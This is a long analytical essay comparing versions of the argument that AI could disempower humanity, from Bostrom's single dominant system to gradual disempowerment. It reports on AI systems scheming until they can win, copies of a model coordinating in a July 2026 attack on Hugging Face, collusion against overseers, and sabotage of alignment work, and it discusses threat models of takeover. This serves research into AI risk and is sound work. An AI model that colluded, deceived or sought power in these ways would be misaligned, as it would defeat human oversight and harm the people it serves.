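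A better reply is that if AI improves faster than other countries can adapt, their arsenals may be vulnerable for a time. Covering the ocean floor with sensors would alarm a country's rivals, but using AI to get more from data it already had might not. Winter-Levy answered that governments adopt new technology slowly, especially when a mistake could start a nuclear war. That would delay an attacker, but it would also delay the defender, which may not know that it needs to hurry.

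The rival could also act before it becomes vulnerable. Barnett and Scher considered a world where countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They also listed a Russian threat of nuclear war among the ways a national project could fail. So nuclear weapons may stop a country from gaining a decisive advantage, but a race for that advantage could still cause a nuclear war.

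The nuclear argument is a strong objection to domination by a state but a weaker one to takeover by AI. Deterrence requires that the attacker has cities to lose and that the victim knows whom to strike. An AI system spread across several countries' data centres might meet neither condition. In *AI 2027*, the killing starts with a disease, after people have come to trust the machines. Retaliation could still destroy power stations and chip factories that an AI system needs, so the system would have some reason for caution.

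### How large the leads are

A project needs a substantial lead before it can gain a decisive advantage by Bostrom's route. *If Anyone Builds It* cites *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, a 2024 report by Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI. They estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about a year, but strong open models have appeared since. Among closed models, the lead changes hands quickly. On 7 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. By 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 had passed both.

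The lag between two developers is how long the second takes to match what the first has already done, which is different from how long the first one's model stays at the top. One company could stay in front for two years with a rival always a week behind. Two companies could also take turns in front every month while both stayed many months ahead of a third.

How far a lag puts the leader ahead depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every d months, a leader with a lead of L months is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. One could take d from METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Amadori and colleagues gave a doubling time of seven months. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, each put the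 recent doubling time at about four months, though the institute used the length of task that systems complete with an 80% success rate.

If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lag makes the leader twice as capable as the follower. At that rate, the lags of three to nine months in *AI 2027* make the leader 1.7 to 4.8 times as capable, and the one-month lag in the 2026 scenario makes it 1.2 times as capable.

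A factor of two on this scale means, for example, that one system can complete sixteen-hour tasks and the other eight-hour tasks. That difference may be worth a great deal to a software company, but it is little help in predicting who would win a conflict. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and power also depends on computers, factories, soldiers and allies, so even a large difference could be useless against submarines. A small difference could still matter enormously if it lay at a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

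Public releases are also a poor guide because companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Most of OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 experiments, for example, ran on an unreleased model. Two companies with equally good products might therefore have very different systems in their laboratories.

### What automated research would have to do

If AI speeds up a company's research, the same lag becomes worth more. Suppose that capability normally doubles every four months, and that the leader automates its research before anyone else can. Its rival carries on at the old pace until it reaches the same point. By then the leader is ahead by these factors:

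| Leader's research speed | Leader's doubling time | Rival one month behind | Rival four months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months | 1.2 | 2 |
| Twice normal | 2 months | 1.4 | 4 |
| Ten times normal | 12 days | 5.7 | 1,024 |

At the tenfold speed in *AI 2027*, a four-month lag would be enough for the kind of lead Bostrom described, but a one-month lag would give a much smaller one. The leader would have to work 24 times as fast as before to reach a factor of 64 with a one-month lag. The authors' decision to shorten the lag in 2026 therefore matters a good deal to the claim that one company would pull away.

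The table favors the leader because it is based on the assumptions that the speed-up arrives all at once, applies to everything that makes AI more capable, and doesn't reach the rival through theft, hired staff or published research. Barnett and Scher noted that progress might instead require more computing power than the United States owns. If experiments have to wait for available computers, ten times as many ideas won't produce ten times the progress.

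In 2026, more than one company reported progress in automating AI research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results.

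None of this yet looks like a tenfold speed-up. Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the gain from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about 16 points a year. There is also no sign that one company has automated its research while the others have not. If one company did pull far ahead, public scores might not show it at first, because the company could keep its best systems for its own research. Outsiders would need to know how fast each company's unreleased models were improving and how much of that work its rivals could already do.

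## What the versions share, and what each weaker premise costs

Evidence about how much better one company's AI is than another's matters directly to Bostrom's argument and much less to the others. Even if every company had equally good AI, the companies in Critch's argument could still automate, and the AI copies in Karnofsky's could still act together. The table compares seven versions on the five questions. It leaves out Christiano's first story, in which institutions chase measurable goals, because on these questions it is close to the gradual disempowerment argument.

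| Version | Who gains power? | Advantage over whom? | What capability? | Power-seeking needed? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One AI system | Everyone else, including rival AI projects | Enough to dominate the world | Yes | Slow progress and short lags between developers |
| Christiano's second story | A mixed population of systems | The people who supervise them | Outthinking any monitor | Yes | Training rarely produces influence-seekers |
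| Critch | Automated companies | Human workers, and firms that rely on them | Doing nearly every job and sustaining an economy people can't shut down | Not by any one system | Firms that keep people in charge compete successfully |
| Carlsmith | One AI system or many | People, and any AI that stays on their side | Beating the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and overcoming all opposition | Yes | People can contain the strongest agents without relying on other agents |
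| Karnofsky | A huge number of copies | All of humanity | Human-level work | Yes | Copies report one another to people |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that AI runs | People who compete for the same roles | Doing nearly all influential work better and more cheaply | No | AI does most work and institutions still serve people |
| Kasirzadeh | Nobody for long | Nobody in general | Forging evidence, attacking infrastructure, helping make pathogens, automating many jobs | No | Societies absorb repeated shocks without becoming more fragile |

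Yudkowsky and Soares fit Bostrom's row if one system wins and Carlsmith's if several do.

Four of the versions require AI systems that seek power and three don't, but this division differs from the one between a single system and many. Christiano and Karnofsky dropped the assumption of a single dominant system but still assumed that AI systems would have hostile motives. Kulveit's group and Critch dropped both assumptions, so they needed another explanation for why people would be pushed out.

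Losing control also means different things in different versions. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguished three kinds of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people can no longer build a good life, for instance because they can't get food or form friendships. Under disenfranchisement, humanity has no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Having power over someone doesn't always disempower them. In an example Bales borrowed, a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but they agree to this and benefit from it.

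A hostile singleton could impose all three at once. In the gradual disempowerment argument, disenfranchisement comes first, and people might live comfortably for a long time before incapacitation, if it ever comes. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people lose electricity and public order even though no AI rules them. Bales studied only cases in which AI systems seize power. He concluded that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI power and called the case for expecting such power speculative.

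All the authors claim that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits permanent disempowerment into two conditions, that people lose meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way of getting it back. A dominant system could bring about both, but if no system dominates, an advocate has to explain separately why people would never regain their influence.

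### Which premise entails which

The collective premise is strictly weaker than the single-system premise. The single-system premise entails it, because a system capable of complete world domination could kill everybody or keep them powerless for good, and a group can have one member. But the collective premise could be true even if no single system were capable of world domination. Suppose one AI system runs a country's power grid, another its communications and a third its armed forces. Together they might be able to crush any resistance, even if people could stop any one of them with the help of the other two.

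The replacement premise doesn't follow from the collective premise. AI systems might be able to take power by force while people were still better at nursing and friendship.

It is less clear whether the replacement premise entails the collective one. People could lose almost every role to thousands of specialised programs, each the best available at its own job, from surgery to drafting laws. This could happen even if none of the programs could plan beyond its own task, and people might still be able to switch them off. But a program good enough to run a ministry would probably understand a good deal about power, so it may be impossible to fill nearly every role with programs this narrow. Moving to the replacement premise changes the claim, and we can't assume the new claim is weaker.

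Kasirzadeh's hypothesis doesn't depend on any of the three premises. In her 2040 scenario, humans still do most of the old jobs, and the AI systems might be unable to take over the world, separately or together, even if they all tried.

### Does full replacement bring the collective premise back?

If AI took over nearly all roles, including those in farms, power stations, police forces and armies, the systems could disempower everybody simply by refusing to work for them. Bales similarly argues that if AI systems became numerous and capable enough, ran crucial military and economic systems, and used that position to gain wealth and political power, they could plausibly control people if they wished to. On this view, the gradual disempowerment argument includes the collective premise after all.

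This is right about the end of the process. Anyone who expects AI to replace people completely can't also claim to assume weaker AI than Carlsmith did. It also means a society that peacefully handed everything over to AI would be exposed to a takeover afterwards, even if nobody had plotted one.

People could lose much of their influence before AI systems are able to take over. If AI did most office work while people still staffed the army, an AI revolt would fail, but wages and tax revenue from workers might already have collapsed. The gradual disempowerment argument also doesn't require AI systems to ever use their ability to take over.

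The word "disempower" causes some of the confusion. In a broad sense, AI disempowers people whenever it causes them to lose power, even without intending to. Any argument that ends with people losing control because of AI, including Kasirzadeh's, makes the collective premise true in this sense, but the premise then adds nothing to the conclusion. To be a claim about capability, the premise has to mean that AI systems could take power and keep it if they tried, and the gradual argument doesn't start from that claim.

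### What a weaker premise does to the odds

A weaker premise is more likely to be true, but less follows from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the single-system premise has a 10% chance of being true and that disaster has a 90% chance of following if it is. This route then contributes 9 percentage points to the total risk.

Now suppose the collective premise has a 60% chance of being true. This includes the original 10%, because the single-system premise entails the collective one. In the other 50%, AI systems could disempower humanity only as a group, so people have more ways to stop them. If the chance of disaster in these added cases is 10%, they contribute 5 percentage points, and the total chance of disaster rises from 9% to 14%. But the chance of disaster given the premise falls from 90% to about 23% (14/60).

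Widening the premise can't reduce the total, because it only adds cases. The mistake would be to keep the old 90% and multiply it by the new 60%, which gives 54%, nearly four times the correct answer. Almost everything depends on how dangerous the added cases are:

| Chance of disaster in the added cases | Total risk | Average chance of disaster, given the wider premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 16% |
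| 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 50% | 34% | 57% |
| 90% | 54% | 90% |

Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that AI companies turn out to have only short leads over their rivals, and someone lowers the probability of the single-system premise from 10% to 2% but leaves the collective premise at 60%. The total risk falls from 14% to 7.6%. An advocate may be right that the argument never needed one dominant system, but would still have to lower the estimate, because the cases that became less likely were the most dangerous.

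This calculation doesn't apply to the replacement premise, since neither premise clearly contains the other. If someone estimated a 14% risk through the collective premise and a 5% risk through the replacement premise, the total could be anywhere from 14% to 19%, depending on how much the two estimates overlap.

Readers of the gradual disempowerment paper disagree sharply about how dangerous the added cases are. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects a voluntary handover by default, even if developers learn to make AI do what its users want, and thinks humans are unlikely to survive it for long. A set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rates the danger much lower, with a guess that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or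 a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Neither estimate rests on a calculation, but the notes give more detailed reasons.

### What has to carry the missing weight

If one system can easily take over, its ability explains most of the disaster, and it needs only a modest reason to act. If takeover is hard, or nobody attempts it, something else has to explain the disaster.

Christiano's second story relies on correlated misalignment, meaning that many systems have bad aims for related reasons. If the systems act separately, they must also fail close together in time, as Carlsmith noted. Suppose ten systems went rogue at random times over ten years, and people needed a month to contain each. People would usually face only one at a time. If a single event set off all ten in the same week, the same people with the same tools might fail to contain them.

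Karnofsky's version depends on AI systems coordinating, as do the cases of collusion Carlsmith described. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence that copies of a model can work together, but AI systems with different aims would also need a reason to prefer a deal with one another to a deal with people. Bales thought their cooperation would depend partly on whether people have anything to offer such an alliance, and on whether AI systems have better ways of cooperating with one another than with humans. People own nearly everything at the start, so they have a lot to offer then. They would have much less after AI had done most of the work for a long time, so coordination against them is easier to explain late in the process than early.

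The arguments of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues rely on competitive pressure. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that some humans would remain very rich despite this pressure. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, developers can make more copies until those wages fall to the cost of running them, and governments can tax what is left. Competition doesn't obviously require AI to own anything either, because a person can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it. The humans who remained rich could pay for the culture and the policies they wanted.

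The notes also include an attempt at the best case for the other side. In this scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the models. The AI spends some of its effort on worthless aims of its own but doesn't seek power. People who tolerate this get ahead of those who don't, and they adopt beliefs that excuse it, such as the belief that AI has a right to its own projects. They then prefer AI that doesn't tell them what they are losing. Careful investors keep their shares but have to use the same AI to keep up. Humanity as a whole controls less and less, even as each careless person gains relative to other people.

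This story is coherent, and it explains how even owners could lose control. But it depends on the AI being somewhat misaligned, and the notes give a reason to doubt that AI would stay that way for long. Throughout this period, millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, thinking perhaps a hundred times faster than people. If they are fairly trustworthy, they should make progress, and their successors should be better aligned. If they deliberately sabotage the work, the danger is again that AI seeks power. The gradual version is most distinctive if AI neither improves nor rebels for years, or if people learn how to align it and decide not to. They might well decide not to if flattering AI sells better, so the objection makes the story less likely but doesn't rule it out.

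All the versions without a dominant system also require humans to fail to correct what goes wrong. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends almost entirely on this failure, because each disruption leaves society less able to recover from the next. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Critch would answer that people will go through it if they expect their competitors to.

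### Remedies that pull in different directions

If one system is going to dominate the world, its goals matter most. Developers have to get them right before the system is strong enough to resist correction, and if they succeed, it could protect people from every later system. If many systems share power, making one of them safe helps only as far as it can restrain the rest.

Carlsmith called work on an AI system's goals *motivation control* and work on what it is able to do *option control*. He compared them to preventing crime by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Option control has already failed if a system can dominate the world. If the threat comes from a group of systems, people can try to disrupt their coordination, for instance by monitoring the messages between them and giving them different incentives. These measures do little about gradual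 disempowerment, because it does not involve AI systems plotting together.

Kulveit's group wants to preserve human influence over institutions, but *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that this could do harm. If there is strong evidence that an AI system is well aligned and wiser than people, keeping it out of important decisions would be like letting a ten-year-old make them. Bales's example of a basketball coach partly supports the objection, since the players are better off with someone else in charge. But the players can leave the team or get the coach sacked. The important thing to protect may therefore be people's ability to dismiss the AI. This would still require some human jobs, though fewer than Kulveit's group might want, because people would have to be able to take over work such as running a hospital at short notice.

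Some human roles would be worth protecting under several versions of the argument. Human soldiers and power station engineers can refuse to help a rebellious AI or a government that no longer cares what its citizens want. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends research on how armed forces can best use the mental abilities in which people still surpass AI models. That would help only as long as people keep this advantage.

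Other remedies conflict. Suppose a country has ten AI companies and its government could merge them into one project. This would reduce the competitive pressure that worried Critch, and might give developers more time to check each system. But every copy would then be trained by the same method, so a flaw in that method could affect them all, and whoever ran the project would have enormous power. Keeping the ten companies separate would spread the risk of bad aims, provided that they really used different methods, but would leave them under pressure to compete. To choose well between these options, a government has to decide which version of the argument it finds most plausible.

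Kasirzadeh similarly contrasted central and distributed oversight, and proposed using both. For a sudden takeover, she recommended controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulating harms, she wanted separate bodies to watch different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks. Aligning AI with its users would do little to prevent the disaster in her scenario and could make it worse, because a criminal who wants to attack a power grid also benefits from AI that follows instructions.

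The versions also suggest different timetables. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, work on takeover is urgent because people may be unable to resist once the danger is obvious, whereas a gradual loss of influence leaves time to study the problem as it develops, with better AI to help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that the decline in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. Even if people do detect it, the longer they wait, the more bargaining power they lose as AI takes over their work.

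## Refinement, rescue or a different theory

Researchers who know these arguments well disagree about how the later versions relate to Bostrom's. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, who worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, identified three features of Bostrom's case: the danger comes from AI with the wrong goals, AI capability will jump discontinuously, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. Newer arguments lack some of these features. Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI researcher, still saw the danger as coming from AI with the wrong goals but dropped the jump. Other people worried that someone would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values. Adamczewski thought these other risks would rarely be existential. He also thought advocates had generally set out the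 newer arguments in less detail than the early ones.

That criticism was fair in 2019, when most of the alternatives were blog posts. Two years later, Carlsmith's long report supplied the missing detail for one version of the argument.

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague who supplied many of Adamczewski's ideas, went further. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considered AI safety a high priority. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he found some newer arguments plausible but fragile, because nobody had yet set them out at length. He also warned that people who had overlooked problems in the old arguments might be no better at judging the new ones.

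Carlsmith replied in a footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He saw drift in places, but for him and various people he knew, the "basic thrust" had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were wrong they might have reason to disempower humans. He did not consider a discontinuous or concentrated takeoff essential to this argument, though some people did.

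Sammy Martin took a position between Garfinkel's and Carlsmith's. In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, he distinguished sudden jumps from progress that is fast but continuous. He later told Garfinkel that early writers had correctly argued, in the abstract, that capable enough AI would eventually produce very fast progress. In his view, they applied this argument too literally when they assumed that the speed-up would come suddenly and inside one particular AI. Martin compared what followed to the early years of a science, when researchers start with a vague picture and fill in the details.

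Garfinkel agreed with part of this. He wrote that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses weren't false, but established much less than people had supposed. He thought the claim about growth was different. Yudkowsky and Hanson had both expected growth to become much faster, and had argued about how sudden and localised the change would be. If the change turns out to be neither, the classic argument had a false premise that added detail can't fix.

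Garfinkel had the stronger argument in this exchange, because Bostrom's claim was specific. Bostrom estimated the gaps between past rivals in months and explained why a lead would widen. But Adamczewski and Garfinkel did not quite address his argument when they criticised the idea of a sudden jump, since in Bostrom's example a year-long takeoff produces a winner without one.

Commenters on a LessWrong post about the epistemology of AI risk argued over whether the change was evidence against the older arguments. One reasoned that if those arguments had been sound, researchers would have refined them instead of producing new ones. He counted some later work as refinement, such as the idea that a system may learn goals that differ from the ones its training rewards. But he could not fit Christiano's "going out with a whimper" into Bostrom's model. Another commenter replied that a researcher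 who describes a problem Bostrom never discussed gives us no reason to think Bostrom was wrong. That is true if the researcher is adding an argument to Bostrom's, but not if the researcher has stopped believing Bostrom's argument and is replacing it.

### What researchers believed in 2020

A survey offers some evidence about which of these was happening. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been responsible:

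- One hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of complete world domination.
- Many AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's second story.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in his first story.
- AI makes a war between humans worse.
- Someone misuses AI deliberately.

The median answers for the five scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. So by 2020 these researchers did not, as a group, regard a single dominant AI as the main way things could go wrong. But they disagreed a good deal. A quarter of them gave the single-AI scenario 5% or less, a quarter gave it 20% or more, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one of them. They also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

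Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario since their first year in the field. The researchers pointed out that respondents might have come to think other disasters would happen first, so the drop may not be a retreat from the scenario. Estimates could also fall because the question was about each scenario's share of the total risk. Suppose a respondent gives the single-AI scenario a 5% chance and all other AI catastrophes together another 5%. The single AI then accounts for half of the risk. If she later raises the others to 20%, its share drops to a fifth, even though she still gives it a 5% chance.

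The scenarios could also overlap. In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of the survey's authors advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and treat them only as signposts. The researchers surveyed already took AI risk seriously enough to work on it. According to the post on the epistemology of AI risk, people who find the first few arguments weak stop reading, so most of those who know the arguments well are believers. The survey therefore helps establish which version of the argument believers favoured, but it offers little evidence about whether any version is correct.

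Surveys of wider groups have usually asked a broader question. In AI Impacts' large survey, the median machine learning researcher appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%. Clarke noted that the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers did not ask in detail how a disaster would happen.

### Was a single dominant AI ever part of the core?

If the single-system premise always belonged to what Lakatos called the protective belt, advocates must have held some broader claim. Garfinkel suggested one in his exchange with Martin, that if people create AI systems more powerful than themselves, with goals that diverge from their own, the result will be bad because people won't be able to stop them. He deliberately left fast progress out of this "intuitive core". Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* likewise bases its analysis on two premises, that AI systems will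 become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise refers to a single dominant system. Bostrom's comparison with gorillas doesn't depend on one either, since no single human rules the gorillas.

Bostrom's 2014 book is evidence against this reading, because his argument for doom relied on a decisive strategic advantage and he kept his chapter on many competing systems separate from it. Carlsmith's footnote is good evidence of what he and the people he knew thought, but he wrote it seven years later, after many researchers had lowered their estimates. The premise may therefore have been central to other people's arguments even if Carlsmith's didn't need it.

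The broader claim, that powerful AI with bad goals would be dangerous, also predicts little until someone specifies whom the AI must overpower and how. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate an orbit by adding masses and positions to Newton's laws. Garfinkel was unsure whether there was any good way to turn the intuition into a rigorous argument. Carlsmith called the comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight", because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice yet have never controlled what happens to mice. If greater intelligence brings control only in some circumstances, the argument needs auxiliary claims about which ones, and its conclusion depends mostly on those claims.

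### Did advocates weaken the core?

For the core to have weakened, some people must have considered the single-system premise essential and then given it up. Garfinkel is the clearest example. He recalled that a few years before 2020, the people in the effective altruism movement who cared most about the long-term future had felt the risk was very high and human-level AI would probably arrive suddenly. By 2020 they were less confident of a sudden arrival and worried about a wider range of dangers.

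By contrast, another participant in the same discussion remembered that by the summer of 2017, staff at important organisations were already saying that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model". This participant knew of few people who had changed their minds. Instead, younger researchers who tended to agree with Christiano had joined. A reader of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* similarly suggested that some people already feared mainly misuse in 2010, but that the field only came to include them later.

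The survey suggests that many individuals did change their views, so newcomers can't fully explain the shift. But newcomers do complicate the charge of retreat, because a researcher who never believed in a single winner hasn't abandoned anything by arguing from many systems. Some who did believe in one, including Yudkowsky and Soares, still find it plausible. The field's public case became weaker on this point between 2014 and 2021, but not all of its members had changed their views.

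### Is gradual disempowerment a separate programme?

A separate programme would have a different core and its own plan of research, and it could succeed even if Bostrom's failed. The gradual disempowerment argument comes close. Its central claim is that institutions serve people because they need people, which Bostrom's argument does not require. Kulveit and colleagues compared automated states with oil states, and developing that comparison requires political economists more than experts on AI goals. Proof that no AI system would ever seek power would defeat Bostrom's argument but not this one.

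Kasirzadeh fits the description even better. She deliberately kept the usual conclusion, a catastrophe for humanity, partly because most writing on existential risk from AI concerns humanity, but she argued for it in a different way, using systems analysis.

Gradual disempowerment still overlaps with Bostrom's argument. In 2014 Bostrom had already described the replacement of human workers, and Critch's automated companies link Bostrom's multipolar chapter to the later work. Full replacement would also bring back the collective premise. Someone who treats gradual disempowerment as a new theory should judge it on its own evidence, not on the credibility or mistakes of Bostrom's argument.

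### Did language models force the change?

Christiano and Critch both wrote before ChatGPT, so the spread of chatbots can't explain why they turned to many systems. The table adds the dates of other changes:

| Date | Change in the argument | State of language models |
|---|---|---|
| By summer 2017 | Researchers say that the older model has been replaced, by one participant's recollection | Before the first GPT model |
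| February 2018 | Christiano publishes an influential post against a fast takeoff | Before the first GPT model |
| January 2019 | A blog post lists six separate arguments for AI safety | A month before OpenAI announced GPT-2 |
| March 2019 | Christiano tells his two stories | A month after that announcement |
| March–April 2021 | Critch and Carlsmith write | After GPT-3, before ChatGPT |
| September 2022 | A paper argues that existing AI can contribute to existential risk | Two months before ChatGPT |
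| January 2024 | Kasirzadeh publishes the accumulative hypothesis | After GPT-4 |
| January 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues publish gradual disempowerment | After GPT-4 |

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (January 2019) followed a conference where the author was struck by how varied people's reasons were for thinking AI safety important. The post sets out six arguments, any one of which a person could believe without the others, although the author admitted that they overlapped and that the categories were subjective. So several researchers had moved away from the premise of a single dominant AI before language models could write a convincing page of text.

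The case is less clear for the gradual versions, which took their full form after ChatGPT's release, but their main ideas are older. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that discussions of existential risk should cover systems well below human level, including those available at the time.

Garfinkel doubted that new evidence could fully explain the change. Critics could have published many of the arguments for continuous progress a decade earlier, and some did. Machine learning had also largely overtaken older methods by the time Bostrom's book appeared. If Garfinkel is right, advocates were mostly responding to criticism, not rescuing their theory from a failed prediction, as Lakatos accused Marxists of doing. That leaves the question of why so many people had accepted the premise for so long. Garfinkel concluded that something had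 gone wrong in how the community formed its beliefs. He added that if the newer views are the mistaken ones, then the community went wrong more recently.

### Has any new prediction come true?

*AGI definitional chaos and diagnostic* applies Lakatos's method to the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that optimists about AGI have repeatedly shrunk the definition to fit what existing systems could do, and that their programme is therefore degenerating. It does not assess the claim that one AI system, or many, could disempower humanity. The two cases also differ because a looser definition of AGI lets people declare that it has already arrived, whereas nobody claims that today's AI systems satisfy the collective premise.

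The essay accepts that a degenerating programme can recover, and gives perhaps a 20–25% chance that AI agents will produce a real surprise within two years.

The most useful prediction for the AI risk argument comes from a reader's summary of *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. The reader reasoned that if capability does not jump, people should see weaker AI systems try to deceive them and fail, or fail to hide bad goals. Bostrom, by contrast, expected a strategic system to behave well until it could win. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which the company stopped within days, is much closer to the clumsy early failure the reader described than to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

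The confirmation is only partial, because by Greenblatt's account the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Bostrom could also say that the agents were too short-sighted to wait for a better opportunity. The 2019 summary mentioned early failures as a reason for hope, since people could learn from them. It is unclear whether they will, given that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks.

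The record for the other versions is thinner:

- The July agents coordinated on a large scale, as Karnofsky's copies would have to, but he had assumed coordination instead of predicting it.
- No group of companies like Critch's production web yet exists.
- Nobody has yet tested the prediction of Kulveit and colleagues that institutions will serve people less well as they need them less.
- Nobody has shown that AI-related shocks are leaving society more fragile, as Kasirzadeh's hypothesis implies.

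By Lakatos's standard, Christiano's, Critch's and Kulveit's versions are theoretically progressive, because each predicts something that Bostrom's did not. Christiano's version has also made a little empirical progress if the early failures of 2026 count as evidence for it. If they don't, none of the three has made any yet.

Taken together, the new versions rule out less than the old one. One company pulling far ahead fits Bostrom, ten companies staying level fits Christiano, disobedient AI fits Carlsmith, and obedient AI fits Kulveit's group. Someone who moved freely among these authors could explain almost any outcome, which is what Lakatos disliked about Marxist explanations of the Russian Revolution. But each author's version rules out a good deal on its own. Critch, for instance, would be wrong if human-run firms kept winning. The remedy is to say in advance which version an observation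 would count against, and then to lower confidence in that version if that observation is made.

Advocates who now say "one system or many" have also stopped predicting a single winner, although no observation has yet ruled one out. This breaks Lakatos's rule that a new theory must keep the unrefuted content of the old one, but Laudan would have accepted the change.

### Arguing for one claim and acting on another

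Some critics suspect that advocates defend a modest claim in debate and rely on a stronger one when they recommend action. In a small example from the LessWrong discussion of epistemology, one commenter doubted that a single project would leap ahead, and another asked what this had to do with whether humanity should be thinking about AI safety at all. The doubt has very little to do with that question, but the first commenter was asking whether people must solve the problem before anyone builds powerful systems. That depends heavily on whether they would get a second chance.

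Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, similarly complained that Yudkowsky and Soares implicitly assume a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. The post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is a nickname for explosive self-improvement) quotes him and replies that behaviour can change suddenly even if capability doesn't. It argues that earlier versions of a system may have been scheming for a long time, and that the first version able to take over will act.

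The reply works but is incomplete. If a system will attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 50%, a small improvement that raises the chance from 48% to 52% would take it from perfect obedience to open revolt. But the slightly weaker systems matter here, as they do for Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument. Anyone who uses this reply still has to show that the newest system can defeat those systems or that they won't help to stop it.

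The charge is unfair to people who openly plan for an unlikely event. Adamczewski described three attitudes: some people prioritise AI because they think a discontinuity is probable, some have reasons that don't depend on one, and others focus on the possibility because they see no other way to affect the long-term future. A reader pointed out that he had missed a common fourth attitude, held by people who think a discontinuity is unlikely but likely enough to deserve serious attention. Someone who gives it a 10% chance can admit that it probably won't happen and still spend years preparing for it.

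Such a person should care less if the chance falls to 1%. The charge is fair against someone who answers every doubt about a single dominant AI by pointing to the gradual arguments, but remains just as certain of doom and still insists that humanity gets only one try. Garfinkel avoided this mistake. He gave up the argument that had first made AI safety seem so urgent, but still considered it a priority. He thought the community might have chosen its priorities well anyway, since so few people worked on the problem in 2017, but he found it worrying to be right for poor reasons.

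### Several routes to disaster

Advocates can answer that they never depended on one argument. If there are several independent routes to disaster, describing another one identifies a separate risk rather than rescuing the original argument. One commenter in the epistemology discussion had complained that prominent advocates put too much emphasis on a fast takeoff and too little on the variety of risks.

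The answer is sound if the routes are independent and advocates keep count of them. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 10% chance of leading to disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 27%. If researchers close off one route, it falls to 19%, and an advocate who still said 27% would be rescuing the conclusion.

All the routes except Kasirzadeh's require AI to become far more capable than it is today, so evidence that progress will stall would count against nearly all of them. It is hard to tell from the survey whether researchers who fear one route also tend to fear another. Respondents' estimates for different scenarios were at most weakly correlated, but they were dividing up a single total, so anyone who gave more to one scenario had less left for the rest.

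The respondents gave the highest median probability to "other scenarios", an answer that is harder to defend because most of the scenarios they described in their comments had no public write-up. Adamczewski had complained a year earlier that the newer arguments lacked detail. A scenario that nobody has written down may be real, but critics cannot check what it assumes about AI, and no observation can count against it.
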